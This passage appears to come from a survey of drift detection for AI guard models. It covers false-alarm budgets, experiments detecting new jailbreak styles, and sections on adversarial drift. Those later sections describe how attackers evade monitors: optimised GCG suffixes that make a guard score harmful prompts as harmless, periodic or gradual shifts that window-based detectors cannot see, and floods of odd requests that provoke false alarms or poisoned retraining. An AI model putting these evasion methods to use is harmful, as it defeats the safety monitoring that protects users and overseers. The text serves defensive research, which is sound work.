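*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes detectors that guarantee a minimum average run length, which is the average number of checks before a false alarm. This guarantee is closer to what an operator wants than a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. One version adds one unit of money at every check and keeps betting the total. On unchanged traffic, the total grows by at most one unit per check on average, so an alarm threshold of 365 gives an average of at least 365 daily checks before a false alarm. According to the survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors provide the first provable control of average run length for many problems where the form of the distribution is unknown.

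### When the guarantees fail

All these guarantees depend on how the stream behaves when nothing is wrong. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a conformal martingale on the errors of models forecasting data such as electricity use, road traffic and weather. The 5% false alarm limit allows about seven of 135 runs to raise an alarm, but all 135 did. On artificial streams of exchangeable scores, the same software raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. E-detectors also raised alarms in every run on the forecasting data.

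Some of the alarms on the real data may have been correct, since Han and Qu do not claim that those data were unchanging. But the full system also raised an alarm in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift. The monitored errors came from a filter that kept adjusting its corrections to the forecasts, but the test did not show which part of the system caused the alarms. A fixed guard model does not adjust itself like this, but its scores are still not exchangeable, because requests follow daily and weekly cycles and users copy one another's prompts.

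A betting test worked well in Li's experiment with language model judges, where its assumptions held. Its false alarm rate was 3%, below the 10% limit. Page–Hinkley also stayed within the limit, at 8% and 3% on the two datasets, after Li set its threshold on 60 unchanged streams. But when Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient version, the betting test detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other, compared with 8% and 40% for Page–Hinkley.

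The assumptions held because Li drew the items at random from a fixed set. An operator can get a reliable guarantee for changes in a guard model or its settings by drawing known attacks the same way and replaying them through the model. The operator cannot control which requests arrive in live traffic.

| Method | What it limits | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with Siegmund's approximation | Average run length | Independent, roughly normal counts with a known mean and standard deviation |
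| Bonferroni | Chance of a false alarm over a fixed number of tests | Each test is accurate on its own |
| Simulated threshold | False alarm rate on traffic like the reference | The simulated streams vary as much as real traffic |
| Betting test | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | The normal mean is known and past data do not predict deviations from it |
| Conformal martingale | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Unchanged scores are exchangeable |
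| E-detector | Average run length | Its bets are fair on unchanged traffic |

Simulation with whole past weeks is the most practical choice for a guard model's live traffic, because those weeks include the cycles and copied prompts that break the other assumptions. However, the limited history makes an average run length of a year especially hard to verify, since even a year without a false alarm is compatible with a true rate of up to three a year.

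### An alarm budget

None of these methods determines how many false alarms to accept. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay choose CUSUM settings for factories with a cost model that Lorenzen and Vance published in 1986. It includes the cost of searching for a fault that does not exist, the cost of poor products until workers fix a real fault, and how often faults occur. A simplified version for a guard model is:

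yearly cost = false alarms per year × hours per alarm + changes per year × delay in days × harm per day

An operator can apply it in five steps:

1. Estimate how many hours reviewers need to investigate an alarm.
2. Estimate how many extra harmful requests get through on each day of delay, and decide how many hours of work it would be worth to prevent one. Multiplying the two gives the harm per day in hours.
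3. Estimate how many relevant changes occur each year, for example from past incidents.
4. For several thresholds, find the false alarm rate on past traffic and the delay for a change of the expected size.
5. Choose the threshold with the lowest total cost, then check what share of its alarms would be real.

For the illustrative service, suppose an investigation takes 40 hours and two new jailbreak styles arrive each year. Each style lets through 39 extra harmful requests a day. If the operator would spend 15 minutes to prevent one such request, each day of delay counts as 9.75 hours. Investigations of real alarms take the same time at every threshold, so the table omits them.

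| Average time between false alarms | Hours on false alarms per year | Cost of delay per year, in hours | Total | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 487 | 90 | 577 | 14% |
| 90 days | 162 | 136 | 298 | 33% |
| 1 year | 40 | 201 | 241 | 67% |
| 10 years | 4 | 315 | 319 | 95% |

A threshold that gives one false alarm a year keeps the total hours close to the minimum. The total is still only about 250 hours with a false alarm every six months or every two years, so the exact choice matters little. This helps because the inputs are rough guesses.

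The best threshold changes when traffic is noisier. If daily flags vary three times as much as Poisson noise, a threshold that allows one false alarm a year brings the total to nearly 960 hours because of the 47-day detection delay. The total is lowest, at about 630 hours, with a false alarm about every two months and a delay of 20 days. Only a quarter of the alarms would then be real.

More serious harm also justifies more false alarms. If the operator would spend ten hours to prevent each miss, as might be reasonable for help with biological weapons, the setting with the lowest total hours in the original example gives a false alarm about every 12 days and a detection delay of three days. The total is then about 3,600 hours a year. Reading all 1,000 daily disagreements with a second classifier would take about 3,000 hours a year at 30 seconds each. If the second classifier recognised the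 new style, reviewers would find it on the first day, and the total would be similar. They would also find new attacks that do not reduce the number of flags, which CUSUM would miss.

The shares in the table hold only if random variation is the only source of false alarms. If growth in traffic, new subjects and other harmless changes triggered six more alarms a year, only two of nine alarms at the yearly setting would be real, and the extra investigations would take 240 hours. A higher threshold would prevent few of these alarms if the harmless changes last, because CUSUM would still reach it eventually. Better signals and seasonal reference data would help more.

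Too many false alarms may also cause staff to take real ones less seriously. Singh warns of this "alarm fatigue", in which engineers ignore or disable alerts, but the experiments did not involve engineers, so they don't show how strong the effect is. The budget does not include alarm fatigue, which is a reason to choose the setting with fewer alarms when two settings have similar costs.

False alarms can do more damage when they trigger an automatic response. In the system that Han and Qu tested, each alarm changed the settings of the filter that corrected the forecasts, to help it adapt to drift. During one disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms made one forecasting model's largest error about 12 times as large as it was without the detector. With two other models, the errors grew so large that the researchers had to stop the runs. False alarms could also make a guard model worse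 if it automatically retrained or changed its cut-off after every alarm, and that would do much more harm than taking up 40 hours of reviewers' time.

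## How early detectors notice new attacks on guard models

Leong ran the most direct test of how quickly a drift detector responds to new attacks on a guard model. The 800 runs covered four guard models, five kinds of new prompt, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. The detector usually raised an alarm within 100 requests of the switch to new prompts. However, every request after the switch was of the new kind and most were harmful, whereas a new jailbreak style usually starts as a tiny share of a service's traffic.

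### Eight hundred test streams

Two of the four guard models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are encoders, which are small models that read a text and output a score. Leong trained both on WildGuardMix, a public collection of labeled prompts. The other two, Llama Guard 3 from Meta and ShieldGemma from Google, are decoders, which are language models that can give a safety verdict. They are about a hundred times larger, and Leong used them unchanged.

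Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of one new kind:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts, written by GPT-4o;
- prompts in Singlish, the mixed English of Singapore;
- long conversations with a harmful passage somewhere inside;
- real jailbreaks from public collections;
- harmful prompts with a suffix that the automated attack GCG had optimised to fool DeBERTa.

Leong's detector was a sliding-window KS test that compared the guard model's most recent 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. The delay is the number of requests from the start of the change to the first alarm. Leong paired every run with a control stream of 500 harmless prompts, and counted a detection as valid only if the alarm came after the change and the control stream triggered no alarm.

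By this rule, 694 of the 800 runs (86.8%) were valid detections. In 68 of the other 106 runs, the detector raised its first alarm too early, and in 45 it raised an alarm on the control stream (seven runs had both faults). It did not miss the change in any of these 106 runs. The mean delay was 39.7 requests with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. These figures come from a complete rerun in October 2026, after Leong found that the detector had miscounted tied scores. Before the correction, the rate of valid detections was almost the same, at 86.6%.

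False alarm rates on the control streams were 2.0% for Text-Moderation, 3.0% for Llama Guard, 8.0% for ShieldGemma and 9.5% for DeBERTa. These rates would be far too high for a large service, because each control stream was so short. The detector needed two full windows before it could raise an alarm, so it monitored an average of only 200 requests per stream. The overall rate of 5.6% therefore means roughly one false alarm per 3,600 requests, or about 280 a day in the illustrative service. This estimate is rough because the control streams all used the same 500 prompts.

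### Why delays differed between guard models

The table gives the mean delay in requests for valid detections, averaged over both window sizes.

| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long conversations | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Real jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
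| Optimised suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The detector responded to paraphrases within 28 to 35 requests on the encoders but took 70 to 86 on the decoders. For optimised suffixes the order partly reversed, and the detector was slower on DeBERTa than on either decoder. Leong calls this a crossover and concludes that operators should tune monitoring separately for each guard model. However, the detector responded to suffixes fastest on Text-Moderation, the other encoder, and the difference between encoders and decoders on suffixes was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

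The size of the crossover is also uncertain. Among valid detections, the interaction between guard model and prompt type explains 18.6% of the variation in delay, beyond what each explains separately. Counting the 106 invalid runs as very late detections lowers that share to 2–3%. Leong considers this an artificial stress test because the alarms in those runs were early or false, not late.

Leong did not test what causes the crossover, but the way the KS test works may explain it. In a 100-request window, *d* new requests make up a share *d*/100, and the KS gap is about that share times the gap between new and old scores. With an alarm threshold of 0.28, the test needs 28 new requests if their scores do not overlap with the old ones at all, and 70 if the gap between them is only 0.4. Long delays on Llama Guard and ShieldGemma would then mean that these models gave many paraphrased harmful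 prompts the same scores as harmless ones.

Another of Leong's experiments supports this. For three of the prompt types, Leong checked whether each harmful prompt's score was high enough for "harmful" to count as a plausible label. About 40% of paraphrases met this threshold with DeBERTa and 37% with Text-Moderation, but only 19% with ShieldGemma and 18% with Llama Guard. Across all 12 combinations of guard model and prompt type, the delay tended to be shorter when more prompts met the threshold, with a rank correlation of about −0.85. The detector was therefore generally slower when the guard model missed more of the harm, which is when an operator most needs a quick warning.

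The difference between encoders and decoders may have other explanations. The harmless prompts came from WildGuardMix, which Leong had also used to train the encoders, so the encoders may have scored them unusually consistently. The decoders also differ in size and training data. In an early analysis of the four models, guard models with more varied scores on harmless text appeared harder to monitor (a correlation of 0.97), but the correlation was only 0.21 among six encoders.

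GPT-4o refused to write roughly 14–20% of the paraphrases, and its refusals stayed in the data as if they were paraphrases. Excluding some of these refusals changed the detection delay little, from 38.0 to 37.8 requests on DeBERTa and from 66.6 to 60.8 on Llama Guard. The long conversations have a more serious problem because the software cut every text after 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 examples. The detector still raised alarms within 25 to 47 requests on average, mostly in response to harmless text in an unfamiliar format.

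### Real jailbreaks, embeddings and gradual changes

Leong also tested the detector with real jailbreaks on DeBERTa and Llama Guard. It found the change in 17 of 20 runs (all ten on Llama Guard and seven of ten on DeBERTa), with a mean delay of 32.6 requests. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 64% to 95%. Leong constructed the stream by inserting the jailbreaks after 500 harmless prompts, and did not check whether the jailbreaks were newer than the guard models' training data.

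MMD, which compares embeddings instead of scores, detected the change in all 120 runs of a smaller test with three of the prompt types. The delay was always exactly 100 requests because the program examined only full windows of new prompts. MMD therefore had to distinguish 100 prompts of one new kind, with no old traffic mixed in, from a set of harmless ones. On 30 harmless windows per guard model, it raised no false alarms with ShieldGemma, one each with DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and three with Llama Guard. The KS test also raised an alarm in every run of the main experiment, so MMD's perfect detection rate does not show that it is more sensitive.

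The amount of reference data strongly affected detection. In an earlier version of the study, a betting test seemed better than the KS test at detecting weak changes. Leong later withdrew this result because the betting test had used 500 reference scores and the KS test only 100. When new requests made up 30% of the stream, the KS test detected the change in four of ten streams with 100 reference scores and in all ten with 500. With equal reference data, it was also faster than the betting test, taking 72 requests compared with 123. Operators can easily collect more reference data because harmless traffic is plentiful.

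Gradual changes took longer to detect. When paraphrases replaced harmless prompts over 50 requests, the KS test with the smaller reference raised its alarm after 94 requests on average. When the transition took 200 requests, the delay was 210, and the test missed the change in one stream in ten. The betting test, which uses all the evidence since monitoring began, detected the faster transition after 84 requests and the slower one after 155, and missed none. Even the slower transition would take only about 17 seconds at the illustrative service's request rate, which is extremely fast for a live service.

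### What the alarms respond to

The streams switched from entirely harmless to mostly harmful prompts, so the alarms show that the mix of requests changed. Leong states that the study does not measure a loss of accuracy. A perfect guard model would score the new prompts close to 1 and cause an alarm very quickly, while one that missed them all would score them like harmless prompts and cause no alarm. A further test with attacks that had already fooled DeBERTa came close to the second case.

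Counting flags would also have revealed most of these changes. If a guard model flags 1% of harmless prompts and half of the new requests, the first ten new requests produce about five flags, while ten harmless prompts produce 0.1 on average. The KS test's 40-request delay is therefore not evidence that an operator needs a drift detector for a change this large.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, ran a harder test, in which both the old and the new traffic consisted of attacks. They used 11 attack methods and four language models, and treated each method in turn as unknown. Their detector, Persist-3, reads the internal representation that the attacked language model forms of each prompt. It works as follows:

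1. Measure how far the new prompt lies from typical prompts of each known attack method.
2. Convert each distance into a *p*-value by ranking it among stored examples of that method.
3. Average the evidence against each method over the last ten prompts, and keep the lowest average, which belongs to the best-fitting method.
4. Raise an alarm if even this lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

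A switch from one known method to another should not cause an alarm, because a known method still fits after the switch. In streams that switched to an unknown method after 500 prompts, Persist-3 detected only 45.8% of the switches within the 500 prompts that followed. A second detector, which accumulated evidence over the whole stream, detected 64.8%. Neither detector raised a false alarm on 1,835 streams that used a single known method, and each raised alarms on fewer than 1% of switches between known methods.

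These rates are not directly comparable with Leong's, because the detectors, inputs and false alarm limits differ. But they suggest that detection was easy in Leong's test in large part because harmful prompts were being contrasted with harmless ones. Newer attacks were also easier to detect. The detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance between an unknown method and its nearest known neighbour, so a modest variation on a known attack would often go unnoticed.

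Qian and colleagues also measured whether the alarms stopped attacks. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the stream to a stricter review. Adding this step to Prompt Guard 2, a jailbreak classifier from Meta, raised the share of successful attacks blocked from 30.4% to 37.4% with Persist-3 and 40.0% with the cumulative detector. The increases were about the same for MTK, the internal-signal detector that Tehabsim and colleagues studied. These figures are calculated as if the review always prevented a harmful answer. Each additional attack blocked required about 13 to 19 extra reviews, even though every prompt in the streams was an attack.

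An operator could not apply this detection method directly to all traffic, because it requires a stream that contains only attacks. The guard model's flagged requests come closest to such a stream, but in the illustrative service only ten of the 941 harmful requests flagged each day use the new style. Persist-3 also assumes that a single known attack method explains ten consecutive prompts. When many attackers use different methods at once, their prompts alternate, which could itself trigger alarms. The detection method seems better suited to following one suspicious account or a single campaign.

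### When new requests are a small share

Leong also ran a simulation to test how small the share of new requests can be before detection fails. Leong drew the new requests' scores from a bell-shaped distribution based on DeBERTa's scores for paraphrases, and mixed them into streams of 5,000 requests at rates from 4% to 30%. The table shows the lowest rate at which each detector found the change in at least 80% of streams.

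| Detector | Lowest mixing rate | Mean delay at that rate | Mean delay at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 requests | 1,421 requests (55% of streams detected) |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 requests | 88 requests |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 requests | 97 requests |

The KS test's threshold limits how small a share of new requests it can detect, because the KS gap cannot exceed that share, apart from random variation. In a related experiment on DeBERTa, the threshold was 0.187 with 500 reference scores and 0.292 with 100, so the test should begin to work when new requests make up roughly 20% of the total. A test with DeBERTa's actual scores for paraphrases gave similar results. When the share of new requests rose to 20% over 50 requests, the KS test detected 67–87% of changes, depending on how Leong set the threshold, and when the share rose to 30%, it detected them all.

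The limit would be higher in a large service. With 500 reference scores and a million checks a day, the standard formula for the KS test gives a threshold of about 0.33 for one false alarm a month. New requests would then have to fill a third of the window to trigger an alarm. A longer window would lower the limit but slow the detector's response to a sudden change.

CUSUM and EWMA do better because they use the size of each change in score as well as the number of changed scores. DeBERTa's scores on harmless prompts had a standard deviation of 0.087. Suppose new requests score 0.5 higher on average, which is almost six standard deviations. At a mixing rate of 4%, they raise the overall mean by 0.02, or 0.23 standard deviations. This rise is too small to notice in any single score, but an EWMA with λ = 0.05 averages out most of the noise, making the rise about 1.4 times the EWMA's standard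 deviation. Random variation will then push the EWMA over the threshold sooner or later. At 12%, the rise is more than four times the EWMA's standard deviation, so the detector raises an alarm quickly.

Qian and colleagues' results also favour accumulating evidence. When they limited their cumulative detector to the latest ten prompts, its detection rate dropped from 64.8% to 37.7%. But how a detector accumulates evidence also matters. Leong tested a conformal martingale that kept false alarm rates at or below 1% on all four guard models without separate tuning. On simulated data for Llama Guard with 20% new requests, the martingale detected only 13% of changes, compared with 97% for the KS test.

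The simulation was favourable to CUSUM and EWMA in several ways. The detectors started at the exact moment of the change, so no false alarm could come first. The scores were independent, and the ordinary traffic did not vary from day to day. Leong tested only 20 changed streams at each rate, instead of the planned 100. CUSUM raised false alarms on 6% of unchanged streams and EWMA on 4%, or about one false alarm per 100,000 requests. At that rate, the illustrative service would still have around ten false alarms a day. Leong's contradictory results for CUSUM on mixed traffic are a further reason for caution.

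### Why EWMA failed in the general benchmark

EWMA succeeded here but detected at most 10% of sudden changes of any kind in the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues, who tried many settings and concluded that it was ineffective regardless of configuration. Neither study explains the discrepancy, but differences in their methods probably contribute to it.

Leong's EWMA monitored the scores of a fixed guard model, and each new request could move the score by several standard deviations. In the benchmark, EWMA monitored whether each prediction was right. If a classifier's error rate rises from 20% to 30%, the mean moves by only a quarter of a standard deviation, about as much as in Leong's hardest case. The benchmark classifier also kept learning, which can hide a change from the detector.

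The learning classifier cannot be the whole explanation, because on relabeled electricity data EWMA had an F1 of zero with all five classifiers tested, including OzaBoost, with which Page–Hinkley did well. The choice of threshold and normal level may also have contributed. Leong set the threshold on simulated streams of the same kind as the test streams, whereas the benchmark chose each detector's settings on six other datasets. The benchmark also used Ross and colleagues' version of EWMA, which keeps updating its estimate of the normal error rate, so the estimate comes to include part of the change.

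EWMA is therefore worth trying on a fixed guard model's scores, with a threshold based on the service's own traffic. Its poor benchmark ranking is weak evidence against this use, but the simulation is not enough to show that it would work on live traffic.

### From 4% to 0.005%

In the illustrative service, the new jailbreak style makes up 0.005% of requests. The lowest rate Leong tested was 4%, which is 800 times higher. The number of requests needed to detect the change grows roughly with the square of this ratio, so a delay of 931 requests at 4% would become about 600 million requests, or 20 months of traffic, even if the operator retuned CUSUM for such a small change. CUSUM on the daily flag count needs only about 12 days.

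To reach a mixing rate of 4%, the operator would need a slice of traffic with no more than 1,250 requests a day that includes all 50 new attacks. A filter would have to keep every attack while removing about 99.9% of the other requests. At 1,250 requests a day, 931 requests would arrive in 18 hours. The harm category with 5,000 requests a day gives a mixing rate of only 1%, so at the same scaling CUSUM would need about 15,000 requests, or three days of traffic.

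But however small the slice, the scores may not reveal the 40 attacks a day that the guard model misses. In Leong's simulation, new requests scored higher than ordinary ones, and using a smaller slice would not raise the scores of the missed attacks.

Embeddings could still reveal these attacks. Scaling from the model extraction test by Liu and colleagues, we estimate that MMD would need roughly 2,300 requests from such a slice, or just under two days of traffic. This assumes the new style is as distinctive as the extraction queries were.

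Requests that a second classifier flags but the guard model passes come close to the required concentration. In the earlier example, there are about 1,045 such requests a day, and about 32 of them use the new style, a mixing rate of 3%. The guard model gave every flagged request a low score, so another test of its scores would help little, and reading the requests remains the better check.

### No trial on live traffic

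No published trial seems to have run a drift detector on a guard model's real traffic in its original order. Leong put real jailbreaks into an artificial stream, and Qian and colleagues built their streams from benchmark attacks. Piet and colleagues used dated conversations, but they simulated most of the jailbreaks, and they tested ways to update a detector, not drift alarms. They write that testing on providers' user traffic would be most accurate but is infeasible because of privacy restrictions. Khilar's test on weekly WildChat traffic is the closest substitute, but its attacks were simulated attempts at model extraction.

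A provider could run such a trial on its own stored traffic without releasing any of it. It could replay a month of requests in order, insert attacks in a style the guard model has never seen, and slowly increase their share from a few per million. It could then measure how long the detector takes to notice the attacks and how often weekends, news events and new users cause false alarms. Thirty days of stored traffic, as at Anthropic, would be enough to test a detector meant to respond within days, but too little to verify a false alarm rate of one a year.

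## When attackers change their traffic on purpose

Natural drift, such as students asking about toxins before an exam, happens whichever classifier the service runs. Attackers respond to the classifier, keeping the wording that gets through and dropping the wording it blocks. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, call this adversarial drift and give it three traits: only the malicious items change, the change depends on the deployed classifier, and its purpose is to make that classifier fail. Recorded streams are a poor test of adversarial drift because attackers facing a different classifier would have sent different items, so researchers have to simulate an attacker against each classifier they study.

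An attacker may also take the drift detector into account, in one of three ways.

| Attacker's aim | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Hide the change | Normal scores and flag counts, while harmful replies increase |
| Spread the change over time | Small movements that look like ordinary variation, and a slowly growing difference from old reference data |
| Provoke alarms or bad updates | Frequent alarms about odd but mostly harmless requests, or a guard model that gets worse after retraining |

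### Hiding a change from the scores

When Sethi and Kantardzic introduced the margin-density detector MD3 in 2017, they considered it rare for harmful drift to avoid the classifier's low-confidence region altogether. They later showed in simulations that an attacker can cause this deliberately by submitting items to a classifier, observing its decisions, and then sending only items it is likely to accept with confidence. MD3 raised no alarm on any of the four datasets, which included phishing pages and the mouse movements of bots. Accuracy over the whole stream was 69–74%, about the same as for a classifier that was never updated.

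Sethi and Kantardzic then tested a design called Predict-Detect, which divides the input features between two classifiers. One makes the decisions users see. The other is hidden and doesn't affect them, so an attacker cannot learn about it by submitting items. Attacks that imitate harmless data on the first classifier's features often still differ from harmless data on the hidden classifier's features. The detector raises an alarm when the two classifiers disagree much more or less often than usual.

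This detected the attack on all four datasets. When retrained after the alarm, the better version reached 91–97% accuracy using labels for 2.5% of the items, compared with 94–98% for a method that had every label. But half of each stream was malicious, so disagreements rose far more sharply than they would in the illustrative service.

Redistributing this design's features when retraining after each attack gave about two percentage points more accuracy over five successive attacks, but it moved formerly hidden features into the visible classifier, where attackers could learn about them.

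Text does not divide neatly into separate features, but an operator can keep a whole second classifier hidden. Its verdicts must then have no visible effect, because a refusal based on them would give attackers information about the classifier. The service therefore answers some harmful requests that the hidden classifier has already detected.

Leong used the automated attack GCG to test targeted evasion on DeBERTa, a guard model. Leong streamed ordinary harmless prompts, then 22 harmful prompts whose optimised suffixes had changed DeBERTa's verdict to harmless. The monitor on DeBERTa's own scores missed the switch to harmful prompts in 38 of 40 runs. Four of the harmful prompts lost their suffix because the software cut long texts, but the other 18 had an average score of about 0.01, so the monitor had almost nothing to detect.

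The 38 misses are due partly to hiding and partly to the small number of prompts (22), which would make detection hard for any monitor. Llama Guard, which the attack had not targeted, gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for harmless ones, but its monitor still raised a valid alarm in only 14 of 40 runs. All 40 runs reused the same prompts, so they don't give a reliable detection rate for either model.

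Comparing two classifiers' scores for the same prompt was more effective. In a larger test, Leong ran GCG against DeBERTa on 100 prompts, and 49 ended with a score below 0.5. Llama Guard's scores differed enough from DeBERTa's to flag 37 of the 49. With random suffixes of the same length, the comparison flagged only six, so it was responding mainly to the targeted attack rather than to strange text in general. Comparing DeBERTa with Text-Moderation, which has the same architecture but different training, flagged 46. This suggests that a second classifier can help even if it has the same architecture, but four models are too few to settle whether architecture matters.

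Leong obtained these detection rates with a loose threshold, set so that about 5% of unattacked inputs would exceed it. If 5% of ordinary requests also exceeded it, the illustrative service would have 50,000 disagreement alarms a day.

Disagreement between two models cannot reveal attacks that both recognise. Leong compared two OpenAI models, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, on 50 harmful prompts, 20 of which had suffixes optimised against DeBERTa. The comparison flagged one of the 50, because both models judged the content harmful, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.78. The number of disagreements is therefore a poor estimate of the number of attacks, although the first model alone would presumably have blocked most of these prompts.

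Attackers do better when they also target the second model. Leong simulated an attacker with full access to two related classifiers. Of the 13 prompts that both classifiers had first scored as harmful, the attacker got 6 past both.

### Spreading a change over time

A slow change gives a detector less evidence per day than a sudden one. Suppose the illustrative service's 50 new attacks replace old ones gradually over 100 days instead of overnight. Daily flags then fall by an extra 0.39 each day. CUSUM with the earlier settings does not count the fall for the first 50 days, because it is smaller than the allowance of 0.44 standard deviations. Without random variation, the alarm would come on day 84, after about 1,400 extra misses, compared with day 12 and 468 extra misses for the sudden change. Random variation would usually bring the alarm for the gradual change forward, but it would still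 come much later than the alarm for the sudden change.

Spreading requests out slows the attacker, who gets about 17 extra harmful answers a day before the alarm instead of 39. Only someone who controls a whole campaign can choose that pace. Thousands of people copying a popular jailbreak do not coordinate, and a person who needs a single harmful answer has no reason to wait. Deliberate spreading is therefore more likely in organised misuse, such as model extraction, than when people copy jailbreaks from each other.

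Some changes can escape a detector however much data it has. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, prove this for detectors that compare two windows of a stream. Suppose that at time *t* a share *f*(*t*) of requests comes from distribution *P* and the rest from *Q*. Over a whole window, the distribution depends only on the average of *f* in that window. For two windows with averages *f̄*₁ and *f̄*₂, the difference is

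(*f̄*₁ − *f̄*₂)(*P* − *Q*)

This is zero whenever the averages are equal, even if *f* changes a lot inside each window. So a stream escapes detection if *f* has the same average in both windows of every pair that the detector compares.

Suppose homework questions make up 7% of requests every Sunday and none on other days. Any seven-day window contains exactly one Sunday, so homework averages 1% of requests in every such window. A detector that compares consecutive seven-day windows never finds a difference, although the traffic changes every Sunday.

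Hinder and colleagues work out which patterns escape each common arrangement of windows:

- With two sliding windows of equal length, the pattern must repeat with a period equal to that length.
- With a frozen reference, the pattern must repeat in the same way after the reference period and have the same average as during it.
- With a reference that keeps growing, the share can vary during the initial reference period but must then stay constant at its earlier average.

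The proof for sliding windows assumes that the two averages stay equal as both windows move forward. Any change in *f* from one period to the next must then repeat in every later period. Because *f* is a share, it must stay between 0 and 1 and can't keep rising or falling by the same amount. The change must therefore be zero, so the pattern repeats exactly.

The proof assumes unlimited data, which removes random variation, and a detector that checks continuously using a measure that is zero only for identical distributions. Detectors that process data in separate chunks are weaker still, because they miss any change that averages out within a chunk. For instance, a detector that uses only daily totals cannot detect that all of a day's attacks now arrive within one hour.

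Given unlimited data, both detectors would notice a wholly new jailbreak style, so the theorem is less alarming for this case than it may sound. A frozen reference contains no examples of the new style, so the style could escape detection only if its average share were also zero in every later window. With sliding windows, the repeating pattern would have to exist from the beginning, because its first appearance would create a difference between windows. In practice, a rare style escapes both detectors mainly because the windows contain too few requests, as in the calculations for the illustrative service.

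Using different window lengths reduces the risk from repeating patterns. Hinder and colleagues tested MMD on artificial streams of 1,000 items. With a frozen reference of 100 items, a suitable repeating pattern kept the smallest *p*-value in the stream between 0.28 and 0.63 in most runs. With a reference of 150 items, the *p*-value for the same kind of stream was practically zero. They also note that detectors can avoid this weakness by looking for changes inside a single window instead of comparing the averages of two windows.

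The same blind spot can be useful. When Hinder and colleagues monitored water pressure for leaks, one-day windows caused alarms at weekends, while one-week windows mainly detected the leak. A guard-model operator could likewise use windows of whole weeks to avoid weekend alarms, and add a detector with a different window length to catch changes the first one misses.

### Provoking alarms and bad updates

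Some attackers may want the detector to raise alarms. A burst of harmless requests in an unusual style could trigger one, and the operator would have no good reason to block them. In the illustrative service, where each investigation takes 40 hours, one such alarm a week would add up to 2,080 hours a year, compared with the 40 hours originally budgeted for one false alarm a year. The operator might then raise the alarm threshold, which would delay the detection of real changes.

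The damage is greater when an alarm automatically changes the classifier. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, studied poisoning, in which an attacker puts false data into a stream that a system learns from. Poisoning can cause an unnecessary update, interfere with adaptation to a real change, or use up the budget for human labels. Isolated false items mainly interfere with adaptation. A group of false items with a consistent pattern can also cause a false alarm, because it looks more like a real change than random errors.

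In the first set of tests, Korycki and Krawczyk changed the labels of 5–25% of the items in 12 streams. In the second, they inserted 10 to 100 groups of false data, each with 250 items. Five standard detectors, including EDDM and a version of EWMA, triggered updates to a decision tree. As the number of changed labels grew, accuracy in many cases approached that of random guessing. The groups of false data eventually reduced accuracy below random guessing with all five detectors. This effect is surprisingly large for at most 25,000 false items in streams of at least a million.

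Korycki and Krawczyk proposed a robust detector based on a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct normal items. The detector monitors how the reconstruction error changes over time and raises an alarm when its trend breaks. Two additions protect the network from poisoning:

- During training, the detector limits the influence of items that differ greatly from the rest.
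- A model of the noise estimates which inputs are corrupted, and the network ignores them.

The limit on unusual items helped more against isolated false labels, while the noise model helped more against groups of false data. The robust detector with both defenses did better than the five other detectors on all 12 streams. The network did only slightly better than standard detectors without either defense.

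The size of the improvement is hard to judge. Korycki and Krawczyk define their robustness measure as the share of performance lost, so lower values should be better, but they rank higher values as better. They also assess the detectors by the decision tree's accuracy after updates, which can be misleading, instead of counting correct and false alarms.

Attackers usually have no control over a guard model's training labels, but they gain some if the operator takes labels from user reports or from the guard model itself. Piet and colleagues successfully retrained a detector each week on its own labels, but their simulated attackers did not react to the retraining. In a live service, every attack that the guard model wrongly labels harmless would enter the next training set as an example of harmless text. Liu and colleagues found that a drift detector's reference data has the same weakness.

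### Evidence from malware detection

Malware detection has a much longer record of attackers adapting to classifiers. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark for studying drift, contains more than a million Android apps from 1,380 malware families, collected between 2013 and 2025. *DRMD* (2025) describes how malware changes to imitate harmless apps, which are also changing. It cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to the Google Play Store, while an average company can review about 80 samples a day by hand.

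Researchers responded by looking for apps on which a classifier's verdict is unreliable. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes Transcend, an influential method from 2017. Transcend calculates a *p*-value for each class from how unusual a new app is compared with known examples of that class, rather than relying on the classifier's own confidence. An app that fits its predicted class poorly can go to a human analyst. Its successor, Transcendent, refined the method in 2022. Another method, CADE, measures an app's distance from typical examples of each class.

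*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) credits the 2019 study TESSERACT with showing that unrealistic timing and class proportions in test data had inflated earlier results for Android malware classifiers. A classifier trained on apps newer than those in its test set has already seen some of the changes it is supposed to handle.

Current methods still lose accuracy. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested ten classifiers and four versions of Transcendent on Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Each classifier received 400 new labels a month, mainly for the apps it was least certain about. But every method's F1 fell by 0.81 to 1.61 percentage points a month, and the highest average F1 over the 30 months was only 43.5%.

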